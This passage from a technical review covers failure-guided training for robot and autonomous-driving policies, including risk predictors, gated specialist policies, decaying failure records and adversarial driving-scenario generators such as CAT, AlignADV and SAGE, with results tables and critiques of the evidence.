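This is essentially OFFER's target, applied to the failure probability. It favours contexts where a small change to the policy would change the chance of failure, which aren't always the contexts with the most failures. For example, if a truck lands on the car whatever the car does, the gradient is zero and the policy learns nothing from the crash.

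In a simple model, training adjusts a score $z$, and the failure probability is the logistic function $f = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The derivative of $f$ with respect to $z$ is $f(1-f)$, which is 0.25 in a context where the car crashes half the time, but only about 0.01 where it crashes 1% or 99% of the time. A sampler that ranked these contexts by failure probability would take most of its draws from the one with the 99% crash rate.

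According to a summary by He and colleagues, Feng and colleagues select avoidable crashes and near misses. They make the informative moments more common in the training data and re-evaluate the data using counterfactual simulations, which test what would have happened otherwise. This produces a specialist driving policy that takes over from the ordinary one when the risk is high.

Near misses can also keep supplying a sampler with data long after crashes have become too rare. University of Michigan Engineering reports that near misses are a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated tests. At that ratio, if a car crashed once in a million episodes, a trainer using batches of 400 episodes would see a crash about every 2,500 batches, but a near miss every two or three.

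In tests at Mcity, the method improved the vehicle's safety performance by 90%. The university's announcement doesn't give the crash rates behind this figure or the number of test runs. It also attributes the improvement to the combination of crashes and near misses, so we can't tell from the 90% figure how much the takeover by a specialist contributed.

### A predictor retrained on each new policy

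He and colleagues use a small neural network, the criticality model, to predict which scenarios will lead to failure. It resembles the predictor that Uesato and colleagues trained on weaker agents, but here the training data comes from the policy that is being improved. One round goes like this:

1. Run the current policy and record which episodes fail.
2. Train the predictor on these outcomes.
3. Use its risk scores to build a proposal, and collect new episodes from it.
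4. Draw training batches from the collected episodes in proportion to their importance weights.
5. Update the policy, then return to step 1.

For a finite set $\mathcal{S}$ of candidate contexts, the proposal is

$$q(s) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\kappa(s)}{\sum_{s'}\kappa(s')} + \frac{\varepsilon}{|\mathcal{S}|}$$

where $\kappa(s)$ grows with the risk score $C(s)$. The second term is a uniform share, which does a similar job to reference samples by keeping every candidate possible. If the candidates were originally equally likely, it also limits the importance weight of each choice to $1/\varepsilon$.

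He and colleagues tested repeated rounds on two simulated robots. Go2 is a four-legged robot that walks over bumps and hollows. At each step, the sampler chooses among 10,000 shapes of terrain that differ in distance, sideways position, radius and height. In the other test, ManiSkill, a robot stacks cubes and inserts pegs while the sampler chooses among 1,331 possible pushes. Both tests use a uniform share of 1%, so no choice can have a weight above 100.

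That is a small share compared with the 20% in CeSoR, and a terrain that the Go2 predictor wrongly scores at zero would appear only 1% as often as it originally did. But the sampler uses the risk scores only when at least one candidate's score reaches 0.3 for Go2 or 0.5 for ManiSkill. Otherwise it draws uniformly. In ManiSkill, it also draws uniformly for the rest of an episode once the pushes so far are more than 100 times as likely under the proposal as they were originally.

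These scores aren't true probabilities, because He and colleagues removed most of the successful examples to balance the training data. In ManiSkill they kept 20% of them, which multiplied the odds of failure in the training data by five. If the network were otherwise perfect, a score of 0.5 would mean a one-in-six chance of failure. For Go2 they kept roughly one successful step in 100, so a score of 0.3 would mean about a 0.4% chance of failure within the next few steps. The low cut-off for Go2 is sensible because the robot rarely falls.

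ManiSkill's proposal also favors dangerous pushes only moderately. It uses $\kappa = e^{3C}$, so the most dangerous push is at most about 20 times as likely as the safest, and the uniform share narrows that gap further.

The table gives failure rates after each round. "Random" means that the trainer collected the new episodes without risk scores.

| Round | Go2, guided (per 10,000) | Go2, random (per 10,000) | ManiSkill, guided (%) | ManiSkill, random (%) |
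|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.58 | 3.58 | 5.84 | 5.84 |
| 1 | 3.05 | 3.57 | 3.97 | 5.32 |
| 2 | 2.80 | 3.99 | 3.56 | 4.70 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 3.89 | 3.25 | 4.35 |
| 4 | 2.62 | – | 3.11 | 3.97 |
| 5 | 2.45 | – | 3.02 | 3.84 |
| 6 | 2.43 | – | 3.01 | 3.58 |
| 9 | – | – | 2.64 | 3.33 |
| 12 | – | – | 2.34 | 3.36 |
| 17 | – | – | 2.08 | – |

On Go2, nearly all the improvement came in the first three rounds, and the next three lowered the rate only from 2.48 to 2.43. On ManiSkill, the rate kept falling, but more slowly over time. The first round lowered it by 1.87 percentage points, and the last five together lowered it by 0.26.

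The ManiSkill comparison is fairer than the Go2 one because both methods used the same optimizer settings in every round and the new policy acted throughout. On Go2, the two methods differed in training length, loss settings and amount of data. The guided policy also shared control with the original policy, while the random policy did not. The gap between the Go2 columns therefore can't be attributed to the sampler alone.

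The ManiSkill average combines two tasks with very different results. On cube stacking, random collection was slightly ahead from round 6 to round 10, and by round 12 guided collection led only narrowly, with 1.77% failures against 1.94%. Most of guided collection's advantage comes from peg insertion, where it had 2.91% failures against 4.77% for random collection. With random collection, the policy stopped improving at peg insertion after round 6 but kept improving at cube stacking. The same policy performs both tasks, so guided collection may have helped mainly by keeping enough difficult peg episodes in the data.

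It isn't clear how much of the gain came from retraining the predictor, because He et al. say they ran no matched experiment with the first predictor frozen. That predictor learned from the original policy's failures and guided the first round, which produced about half of the total reduction on ManiSkill and nearly half of the reduction on Go2 over six rounds. Retraining can only have affected the later rounds, where a frozen predictor might have done almost as well if the order of difficulty stayed the same, or much worse if it changed.

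### Keeping the old policy for ordinary cases

He and colleagues also ran three tests in which robots learned by copying expert demonstrations. Two used LIBERO and RoboTwin, which are simulated collections of manipulation tasks, and in the third a physical arm put a banana on a plate. They trained the predictor on failed runs, used it to select starting scenes, and then trained the policy on expert demonstrations for those scenes. Each test had a single round of retraining.

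The table gives failure rates in percent. The last two columns use a gate, which chooses between the original policy and the retrained one.

| Test | Original policy | Random data alone | Guided data alone | Random data with gate | Guided data with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 1.87 | 1.82 | 2.13 | 1.68 | 1.40 |
| RoboTwin | 14.40 | 20.70 | 16.30 | 14.00 | 13.30 |
| Physical arm | 11.15 | 18.05 | 6.05 | 8.53 | 3.72 |

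On LIBERO, the specialist trained on guided data failed more often overall than the policy it was meant to improve. The failure rate rose from 2.93% to 4.20% on the long tasks and from 0.53% to 1.00% on the tasks about different objects, but fell in the other two groups.

Random data harmed the RoboTwin policy even more than guided selection did, so guided selection can't explain all the harm. Retraining on a limited set of demonstrations can evidently damage a policy however the trainer chooses them. On LIBERO, though, random data hardly changed the failure rate, so a shortage of ordinary cases is a plausible cause of the harm there.

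A small classification experiment by He and colleagues illustrates this shortage. They trained one network on each of two sets of 110 examples, with 10 critical and 100 ordinary examples per set. The first set drew its critical examples from one region and its ordinary examples from ten, while the second drew critical examples from ten regions and ordinary examples from one. On the nine critical regions missing from the first set, the second network was right 77.2% of the time and the first 45.4%. On ordinary cases, the second network was right 70.8% of the time, compared with 92.4% for the first.

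Importance weights can't fix this, because they can't supply ordinary cases that the trainer never collected. RoboTwin's guided set had 5,000 entries but only 2,574 distinct episodes, because the sampler chose many of them more than once.

The gate avoids some of the damage by keeping the original policy unchanged and using the specialist only where the predicted risk is high. With $z$ for the information available to the predictor, the combined policy is

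$$\pi(a \mid o, z) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{specialist}}(a \mid o) & \text{if } C(z) > \tau \\ \pi_{\text{original}}(a \mid o) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $o$ is the robot's observation, $a$ is its action, and $\tau$ is a threshold that the developers choose using validation episodes. Go2's gate can switch at every step, depending on the most dangerous terrain that could come next. In the three tests with demonstrations, the gate is set once, based on the initial scene.

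On RoboTwin, the gate gave the specialist 124 of the 1,000 test episodes. In those episodes, the specialist turned 19 failures into successes and 8 successes into failures, a net gain of 11. If it had acted in all 1,000 episodes, it would have failed 19 more times than the original policy. The gate therefore prevented a net 30 extra failures in the other 876 episodes.

The advantage of guided data over random data is less certain when both use a gate. On LIBERO, the difference is 0.28 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.67. The physical test had 50 trials, but a few had such large weights that the effective sample size was only about 12.

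For Go2, the choice of threshold mattered almost as much as the training. During the six rounds of training, the specialist acted only at scores above 0.8. He and colleagues then tried other thresholds on separate validation runs and chose 0.5, which cut the failure rate from 2.43 to 1.47 per 10,000 without another update. That is a reduction of 0.96 failures per 10,000, compared with 1.15 from the six rounds of training.

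This makes the apparent plateau after round 3 hard to interpret. The specialist may have stopped improving, or it may have kept improving in states where the gate didn't let it act. Testing the specialist from each round at several thresholds would help separate the two explanations.

In tests that oversampled dangerous terrain, the combined Go2 policy with the better threshold succeeded in 681 episodes where the original had failed, but failed in 335 where the original had succeeded. Chance probably accounts for part of both numbers. The sampler chooses each piece of terrain based on the robot's current state, so two policies that start an episode with the same random seed can soon face different terrain.

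A gate also needs information that a robot may not have. The LIBERO and RoboTwin gates read the exact state of the scene from the simulator, which a camera doesn't provide. The physical arm's gate uses coordinates extracted from a camera image, but the extraction is specific to bananas and plates. The robot also has to keep both policies in memory.

Using one predictor for training, gating and testing carries a more serious risk. On Go2 and the physical arm, the same network chooses the training scenarios, operates the gate and helps choose the test scenarios. If the network misses a hazard, the specialist rarely trains on it, the gate leaves it to the original policy, and the test rarely includes it. Most tests could then underestimate the failure rate, as in the earlier example of a misleading predictor.

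### How long a failure record should count

Retraining a predictor from scratch is one way to discard old failures. A simpler way, used by many samplers for humanoid robots, is to keep a running record of where the robot falls. The robot has to imitate recorded human movements, and the context is the point in the recording where an episode starts.

*BeyondMimic* (2025) divides a movement into one-second sections and keeps a smoothed failure rate for each. It gives extra weight to the seconds before a fall, because the mistake that causes it usually happens earlier. Some of the sampling is uniform, which keeps the easier sections in training to reduce forgetting.

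The smoothing determines how quickly the sampler stops favoring hazards the policy has mastered. In *PhyGile* (2026), each new measurement of a recording's tracking error makes up 25% of the running average, so an old measurement loses half its influence after about 2.4 new ones. But the average updates only when the recording is sampled, so a rarely sampled recording can keep its old score for a long time. *PhyGile* draws 20% of its samples uniformly, which makes these updates more regular.

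*BlinkMimic* (Chen, 2026) measures the failures separately. In 3.4 minutes on a single graphics card, it trains one simulated humanoid to follow 40 recordings totaling about two and a half hours of movement. Most of that time is spent learning to follow the movements at all. The remaining failures occur during a few difficult movements, such as rolling on the floor and then standing up.

Failures logged during training are a poor guide to where the final policy fails because they come from a different policy under different conditions. The training robots act with added noise under randomised physical conditions. The final policy acts without noise in fixed conditions, and its parameters are a moving average of recent training parameters. Some movements may be impossible to master with the noise and randomisation, so the robots keep failing at them and keep practising them, as with unavoidable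 crashes in driving. A place where only the final policy fails gets no more than the uniform share of practice.

From iteration 1,000, BlinkMimic runs a separate check every 125 iterations. It tests the averaged policy on short stretches that together cover all the recordings, and counts the first fall in each stretch. It then spreads each count over the second in which the robot fell and the ten seconds before. These counts determine where 15% of new training episodes start. Before adding the results of a new check, BlinkMimic multiplies the old counts by 0.7.

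After $n$ iterations, a count therefore keeps a fraction $0.7^{\,n/125}$ of its original weight. Its half-life is

$$125 \times \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.7} \approx 243 \text{ iterations}$$

or about 33 seconds of training.

The half-life is also the time a new hazard needs to overtake an old one. Suppose hazard A has caused one fall in every check for a long time. Its record approaches $1/(1-0.7) = 3.33$. Training then removes A, and B starts to cause one fall per check. After $k$ checks, the two records are

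$$A_k = 3.33 \times 0.7^k, \qquad B_k = 3.33 \times (1 - 0.7^k)$$

which are equal when $0.7^k$ is one half. After two checks, A has 1.63 and B has 1.70, so the sampler already favours B. AdaCVaR's weights, which never discard old losses, make such a switch far more slowly.

A quick change in the record doesn't immediately change what the policy practises. BlinkMimic improves the policy inside a learned model of the simulator, starting from states in stored experience that covers about 400 iterations. In one run, Chen found that a newly discovered hard section received 18.2% of the new training episodes but at first only 2.5% of the starting states for policy updates. The store took about 400 iterations to catch up. A shorter half-life would barely reduce this delay, because old experience would still fill most of the store.

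More practice near the point of failure can help. In the full mix of recordings, the ten seconds before the hardest spot received only 0.6% to 1.5% of new episodes. When Chen raised this to 10%, the robot passed all 256 tests at six checkpoints between iterations 1,750 and 3,000. Without the change, it failed 19%, 3.9% and 2.3% of the time at iterations 2,500, 2,750 and 3,000. Chen ran each version only once, but the robot also stopped failing at that spot when it trained only on the recording containing it, so the movement itself was learnable.

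The evidence for the automatic check is weaker. In an earlier version of the method, the check reduced late failures from 55 to 14 over three runs. In the final version, three runs without the check had 10, 0 and 8 late failures (18 in total), and three runs with it had 1, 8 and 0 (9 in total). Chen says that three runs don't establish an effect. The check also didn't help the final version reach its target in fewer iterations.

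An older method takes almost the opposite approach to outdated records. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, trained agents on computer-generated game levels and scored each level by how badly the agent had predicted its own returns there. A score describes the policy that last played the level, so it becomes less reliable as the agent learns. With $C_i$ for the episode in which the agent last played level $i$, and $c$ for the current episode, the chance of choosing that level for replay is

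$$P(i) = (1-\rho)\,P_{\text{score}}(i) + \rho\,\frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}$$

The second term measures staleness, and $\rho$ sets its share. Under this term, a level the agent last played 1,000 episodes ago is ten times as likely to be chosen as one it last played 100 episodes ago. Jiang and colleagues keep a level's old score unchanged until the agent plays it again, while BlinkMimic gives old counts less weight and rechecks all the recordings at fixed intervals. The staleness term needs no separate tests, but with thousands of levels, a newly dangerous one may go unplayed for a long time.

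Regular checks take more computing time as the collection grows. *OneSteer* (2026) describes a way to estimate a humanoid controller's weak points without simulating the movement. The controller turns random noise into a short plan of movement, and for a well-learned movement, different noise should produce nearly the same plan. A wide spread between plans suggests that the robot will fail. Among the 2% of 7,884 recordings with the widest spread, the robot failed on 90%. The scoring was more than ten times as fast as simulating each recording five times, and the developers used it to choose recordings for further training. A trainer could repeat such a check often, but the 90% figure doesn't show how many failures the check misses lower in the ranking.

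The best half-life depends on how often the remaining failures occur. Suppose a hazard causes a fall in only one check out of ten. With a decay factor of 0.7, the record holds the equivalent of 3.3 checks, so it contains a third of a fall on average and almost nothing much of the time. A factor of 0.95 would hold the equivalent of 20 checks and two falls, but its half-life would be about 1,700 iterations, longer than BlinkMimic takes to reach its target. As failures become rarer, a sampler needs a longer record to capture them, and that record then takes longer to reflect that training has removed them. Running more episodes per check would ease this conflict but require more simulation. Chen tried giving the check's results a larger share of the training episodes, with no clear benefit, but did not try other decay factors.

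## Driving scenarios regenerated for the current policy

Some failures stay in a sampler's records, whatever the half-life of those records, because no amount of training can prevent them. If another car turns sharply into the agent's side, leaving it no time to react, every version of the agent crashes. This failure region doesn't move, so a sampler that targets frequent failures keeps returning to it.

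As the agent improves, unavoidable crashes make up a larger share of the sampled scenarios. Suppose that 4% of scenarios end in an unavoidable crash and that the sampler draws each scenario in proportion to its current failure probability. While the agent still fails in half of the other scenarios, unavoidable crashes make up about 8% of the draws. When it fails in 10% of the others, they make up 29%, and at 1% they make up 81%. Reference samples don't solve this, because they add variety without reducing the weight the sampler gives to unavoidable crashes. If the trainer targets the worst 1% of episodes, all of those episodes may be crashes from which the agent can learn nothing.

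A proposal based on the gradient of the failure probability would give unavoidable crashes no weight, but the failure predictors used for robots estimate only the probability, not its gradient. Another option is to exclude unavoidable crashes from the training scenarios.

### Attacks that a driver could survive

CAT, short for closed-loop adversarial training, is a method from 2023 that turns recorded traffic into attacks on the current agent. A motion-forecasting network proposes several paths for a nearby vehicle, and CAT picks the one most likely to cause a crash. With $\tau_{\text{adv}}$ for the attacker's path, $\tau_{\text{ego}}$ for the agent's path and $h$ for the recorded traffic so far, it maximizes

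$$P(\tau_{\text{adv}} \mid h)\;P(\tau_{\text{ego}} \mid \tau_{\text{adv}}, h, \pi_\theta)\;P(\text{crash} \mid \tau_{\text{ego}}, \tau_{\text{adv}})$$

The first factor is higher when the attacker drives plausibly. The second depends on how the current policy $\pi_\theta$ drives, so the attacks change as the agent learns. The product does not require that the agent be able to escape the attack.

*From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) added that requirement in a method called AlignADV, which tests each proposed path by running a rule-based expert driver in the agent's place. The expert is given the future path of every other vehicle. It brakes if it predicts a collision from the front or side, and accelerates if it predicts one from behind and the road ahead is clear. A path counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of its route.

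They then fine-tuned the forecasting network to prefer solvable paths, using direct preference optimization, a method best known from language models. It learns from pairs in which one path, $\tau_w$, is better than the other, $\tau_l$. If $G$ is the probability that the network gives to a path and $G_{\text{ref}}$ is its value before fine-tuning, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{G(\tau_w)}{G_{\text{ref}}(\tau_w)} - \beta \log\frac{G(\tau_l)}{G_{\text{ref}}(\tau_l)}\right)$$

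where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how far the network moves from its original behaviour. Lowering the loss makes the better path more likely relative to the worse one. If all the paths in a scenario were unsolvable, Mei and colleagues preferred those that let the expert get further before it failed.

The number of unsolvable paths fell from 606 to 20, which raised the share of solvable paths from 96.05% to 99.87%. The attacks still came just as close to collision, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds both before and after.

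The original 4% unsolvable share seems to cover all proposed paths, not just the chosen attacks, because the counts match 32 proposals for each of the experiment's 480 scenarios. Each scenario had more than one unsolvable path on average, and the selection rule picks the most dangerous path. Unavoidable crashes could therefore have made up far more than 4% of the attacks the agent faced.

The expert is also an imperfect test of whether a scenario is solvable. It follows its lane, so a scenario where only a swerve could avoid a crash counts as unsolvable. Some scenarios that count as solvable may require knowledge of the future that no real driver has.

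### Predicting where the current policy will fail

The second part of AlignADV estimates how likely the current policy is to succeed in each scenario without running it there. Like Fingerprint Policy Optimisation, it describes the policy by a fingerprint. Here the fingerprint is the list of steering and acceleration commands the policy gives in 149 fixed traffic situations, some typical and some close to a collision.

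The predictor also uses data from the specific scenario. It takes 20 moments from an earlier run of that scenario and computes what the current policy would do in each. It then rates those actions with value estimates, which predict future reward, from the agent and two previously trained expert policies. It outputs a predicted success probability $\hat p(c)$ for scenario $c$.

Mei and colleagues trained this predictor in advance on runs by policies saved at different stages of learning. Each training example paired moments from one saved policy's run with the outcome from the next saved policy, so the predictor learned to predict a newer policy's outcome from an older policy's run.

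It classified 72.9% of outcomes correctly. Among the 10% of cases where it was most confident of failure, 88.5% were failures. Without the fingerprint, these figures were only slightly lower, at 72.8% and 87.4%, probably because the policy's actions in the scenario already reveal most of what matters.

The sampler draws scenarios in proportion to their predicted failure probability:

$$q(c) = \frac{1-\hat p(c)}{\sum_{c'} \left(1-\hat p(c')\right)}$$

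A scenario with a predicted success rate of 10% is therefore nine times as likely to come up as one with 90%. If all scenarios in the library were originally equally likely, this is the familiar rule of practising scenarios in proportion to how often the policy fails in them. As in RoML, the policy update uses no importance weights.

The formula in Mei and colleagues' "learnability-guided" approach gives its highest weight to scenarios where the agent is certain to fail, so it doesn't measure learnability directly. The approach relies on the solvability filter to ensure that there is something to learn, but a scenario that the expert can survive may still be far too hard for a beginner. In the logistic model of near misses, an agent learns most from scenarios it fails about half the time, yet AlignADV would draw a scenario with a 99% failure rate about twice as often as one of those.

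The prediction also affects practice less directly than it does in the formula. After choosing a scenario, AlignADV often replaces it with a new attack based on the same traffic. The probability of replacement rises from zero to 90% by halfway through training and stays there. In the second half, the predictor mostly determines which traffic situations to attack, and the agent rarely plays the exact scenario that the predictor assessed.

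### How current the predictions are

AlignADV recalculates its predictions every 25,000 steps in a run of one million, and the proposal stays fixed between updates. An episode lasts at most nine seconds, or 90 steps, so at least 277 episodes pass between updates. The library can hold 382 recorded training scenarios and up to five attacks on each, for a total of 2,292. An agent that played one scenario per episode would need several update intervals to revisit them all, so there is good reason to predict outcomes instead of waiting for new ones.

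The predictor's parameters stay frozen throughout training, so only its inputs change as the agent learns. Those inputs can be out of date, because if the agent hasn't played a scenario recently, the only moments available come from an old run. Mei and colleagues suggest continuing to train the predictor alongside the agent in future work.

The experiment did not include an outdated predictor, so it can't show how quickly a proposal goes stale in this setting. A simple test would be to freeze the predictions halfway through training, or to update them every 100,000 steps.

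The closest comparison is with a sampler that used the agent's past results in each scenario. Mei and colleagues also tried random sampling and a static sampler that ranked scenarios by fixed measures of complexity and risk. They tested the agents on 98 separate scenarios, with and without attacks. All figures below are percentages.

| Attacks and sampler | Crashes, ordinary traffic | Route completed, ordinary traffic | Crashes, attacks | Route completed, attacks |
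|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks, random | 18.65 | 73.69 | 40.31 | 65.77 |
| CAT, random | 15.95 | 75.73 | 35.77 | 67.68 |
| Solvable attacks, random | 14.79 | 77.84 | 33.27 | 70.10 |
| Solvable attacks, static | 14.70 | 74.47 | 35.50 | 66.21 |
| Solvable attacks, past results | 14.85 | 77.13 | 34.97 | 69.22 |
| Solvable attacks, predictor | 11.80 | 79.30 | 31.37 | 71.66 |

The third row isolates the effect of solvable attacks. They lowered the crash rate under attack by 2.50 percentage points compared with CAT, and adaptive sampling lowered it by a further 1.90. Adaptive sampling had the larger effect in ordinary traffic, where it lowered the crash rate by 2.99 points, compared with 1.16 for solvable attacks.

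The extra gain under attack is uncertain. The full method's crash rate varied by 3.51 points across training runs, and 1.90 points is only about two of the 98 test scenarios. The sampler based on past results did slightly worse under attack than random sampling, which may be because outdated estimates can be worse than none. But that difference is also small, and it could also arise because past results are sparse.

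AlignADV also learned faster. It took 564,274 steps to bring the crash rate in ordinary traffic below 16%, 40.6% fewer than the 950,002 CAT needed. Using solvable attacks with random sampling was enough to reduce the steps by 27.1%. These figures leave out the preparation, which required runs by many saved policies and two trained experts. For a developer who trains only one agent, this preparation may take more work than it saves.

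None of these comparisons measures the trap. The CAT agent used random sampling, so unavoidable crashes could waste practice but couldn't make the sampler choose them more often. The missing experiment would combine the adaptive sampler with CAT's unfiltered attacks. If the trap matters, an agent trained this way should spend more and more of its training on scenarios it can't survive.

### Making the attacks stronger over time

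Solvability is one way to match attacks to a learner, and strength is another. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, presented SAGE, which controls how aggressive the attacker is. They fine-tuned two copies of the forecasting network, one mostly for causing collisions and one mostly for realistic driving. A weighted average of the two sets of parameters gives a generator of intermediate strength:

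$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{real}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{adv}}$$

Moving the control from fully realistic to fully adversarial raised the share of attacks that hit an agent trained in ordinary traffic from 11% to 28%. CAT's attacks hit the same agent 30% of the time but broke map rules far more often, and some of its paths had cars spinning on the spot.

SAGE raises the chance of an attack from 10% to 90% by the halfway point of training, while the weight on aggression goes from 0.5 to 1. It uses the agent's most recent runs to aim each attack, but the schedule depends only on the number of training steps, so attacks get stronger at the same rate whether the agent learns slowly or quickly. QARL, by contrast, ties the adversary's strength to the agent's performance.

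Nie and colleagues tested each trained agent against every type of attack. The crash rates are in percent, and the average speeds come from the tests with SAGE's attacks.

| Training | SAGE's attacks | CAT's attacks | Rule-based attacks | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 31 | 31 | 33 | 8.98 |
| CAT | 37 | 30 | 39 | 6.85 |
| Rule-based attacks | 33 | 35 | 29 | 5.99 |
| No attacks | 44 | 45 | 46 | 8.77 |

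Each of the three attack-trained agents did best against its own kind of attack, so the result of any single adversarial test warrants caution. That includes AlignADV's, because Mei and colleagues don't specify which generator produced their test attacks. SAGE's agent also came a close second on the other two tests, which is more convincing than its first place on its own.

The agents trained on CAT's attacks and on rule-based attacks crashed less than the agent trained without attacks, but they also drove much more slowly. Against SAGE's attacks, the CAT agent completed only 58% of its routes and the rule-based agent only 50%, compared with 69% for the SAGE agent and 62% for the agent trained without attacks. Unavoidable or unrealistic attacks may teach an agent to drive timidly instead of handling danger.

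### Does SAGE's schedule reduce forgetting?

Nie and colleagues claim that SAGE "alleviates catastrophic forgetting". Forgetting here means that an agent that practises mostly extreme cases may start to fail in normal driving. They support the claim with tests in replayed ordinary traffic, where the SAGE agent had the best overall performance.

That result shows that SAGE's training is compatible with good ordinary driving. It is weaker evidence about forgetting, because an agent that forgot how to drive normally and one that never learned to do it well could get the same final score. SAGE and CAT also differ in both generator and schedule, so comparing them can't show which difference helped.

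The schedule doesn't obviously protect against forgetting. Ordinary episodes are most common at the start and make up only a tenth of training in the second half, when the agent has the most learned behavior to forget. A gradual start may prevent early training from breaking down, as Nie and colleagues argue, but that is a different problem.

AlignADV's results raise a further doubt. The agent trained on CAT's attacks had a lower crash rate in ordinary traffic (15.95%) than the agent trained only on ordinary traffic (18.65%). If the attacks made CAT's agent forget normal driving, they still helped more than they harmed. But that training run may also have introduced the attacks gradually, which would make it a poor test of SAGE's schedule.

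### Turning discovered failures into training data

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, describe a loop in which testing feeds directly into training. Their generator starts from a diffusion model, which produces realistic traffic by gradually removing noise from random paths. It steers a few selected vehicles towards a crash while it limits the change to ordinary traffic. In simplified form, it minimizes

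$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_u}\left[\Phi(\tau)\right] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_u \,\|\, p_0)$$

Here $p_0$ is the model's ordinary distribution of traffic and $p_u$ is the altered one. $\Phi$ is low when the tested driver fails, and the second term penalizes the generator for moving away from ordinary traffic. $\lambda$ here sets the strength of that penalty and is unrelated to the $\lambda$ in SAGE.

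In each round, the generator simulates the current driver, finds the vehicles most involved in risky interactions, and creates attacks with them. The driver then trains on the results, and the next round starts with the updated driver and stronger attacks. The penalty for unusual traffic discourages bizarre crashes, but a crash can still be unavoidable, for example when a car behaving realistically pulls out too late for any driver to stop.

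The generator caused crashes in 60% of test runs on one dataset, compared with 51% for the best existing method. Guo and colleagues then used the failures to improve a rule-based planner. On the scenes used for tuning, the planner's failure rate fell by 100% under weaker attacks and by 43% under stronger ones. On separate scenes, it fell by 30% to 37.5%. These reductions are relative and reported without the underlying rates, so they may represent only a few crashes.

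The algorithm repeats for $R$ rounds, but Guo and colleagues don't state the value of $R$. They compare only the original planner with the tuned one. The experiment therefore supports training on discovered failures, but it can't show whether a second or third round finds new failures, brings back old ones or stops helping.

### Old scenarios as a test for forgetting

*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested its agents on a more varied collection. Its method diagnoses why a driving policy failed and uses a language model to design new scenarios around that weakness. It excludes collisions that no policy could avoid. The tests pooled scenarios from SPHINX and two competing generators, and the retrained SPHINX policies succeeded in 86% to 93% of them on average. The paper doesn't break down the results by the policy version each scenario was made for, so they can't show whether a policy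 lost a skill between rounds.

AlignADV, SAGE and *Evaluation as Evolution* also don't report how a final policy performs on a separate set of scenarios made for its earlier versions. The Go researchers ran a similar test by playing every saved program against every saved adversary.

AlignADV would be a good place to try it, because its library discards the oldest attack whenever a scenario has more than five. If all the recorded scenarios came up equally often, an attack in the second half of training would stay in the library for less than 200,000 steps, after which the agent would no longer practise it directly.

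A trainer could save ten versions of the agent during training, generate attacks on the 98 test scenarios for each, and run every version on its own set and all earlier sets. That would take 5,390 episodes, or at most about half as many steps as one training run. A later version's success on an old attack would prove little, because the attack targets an earlier version's path and the later version may be somewhere else. The informative cases are attacks that one version fails, a later version survives, and the final version fails.
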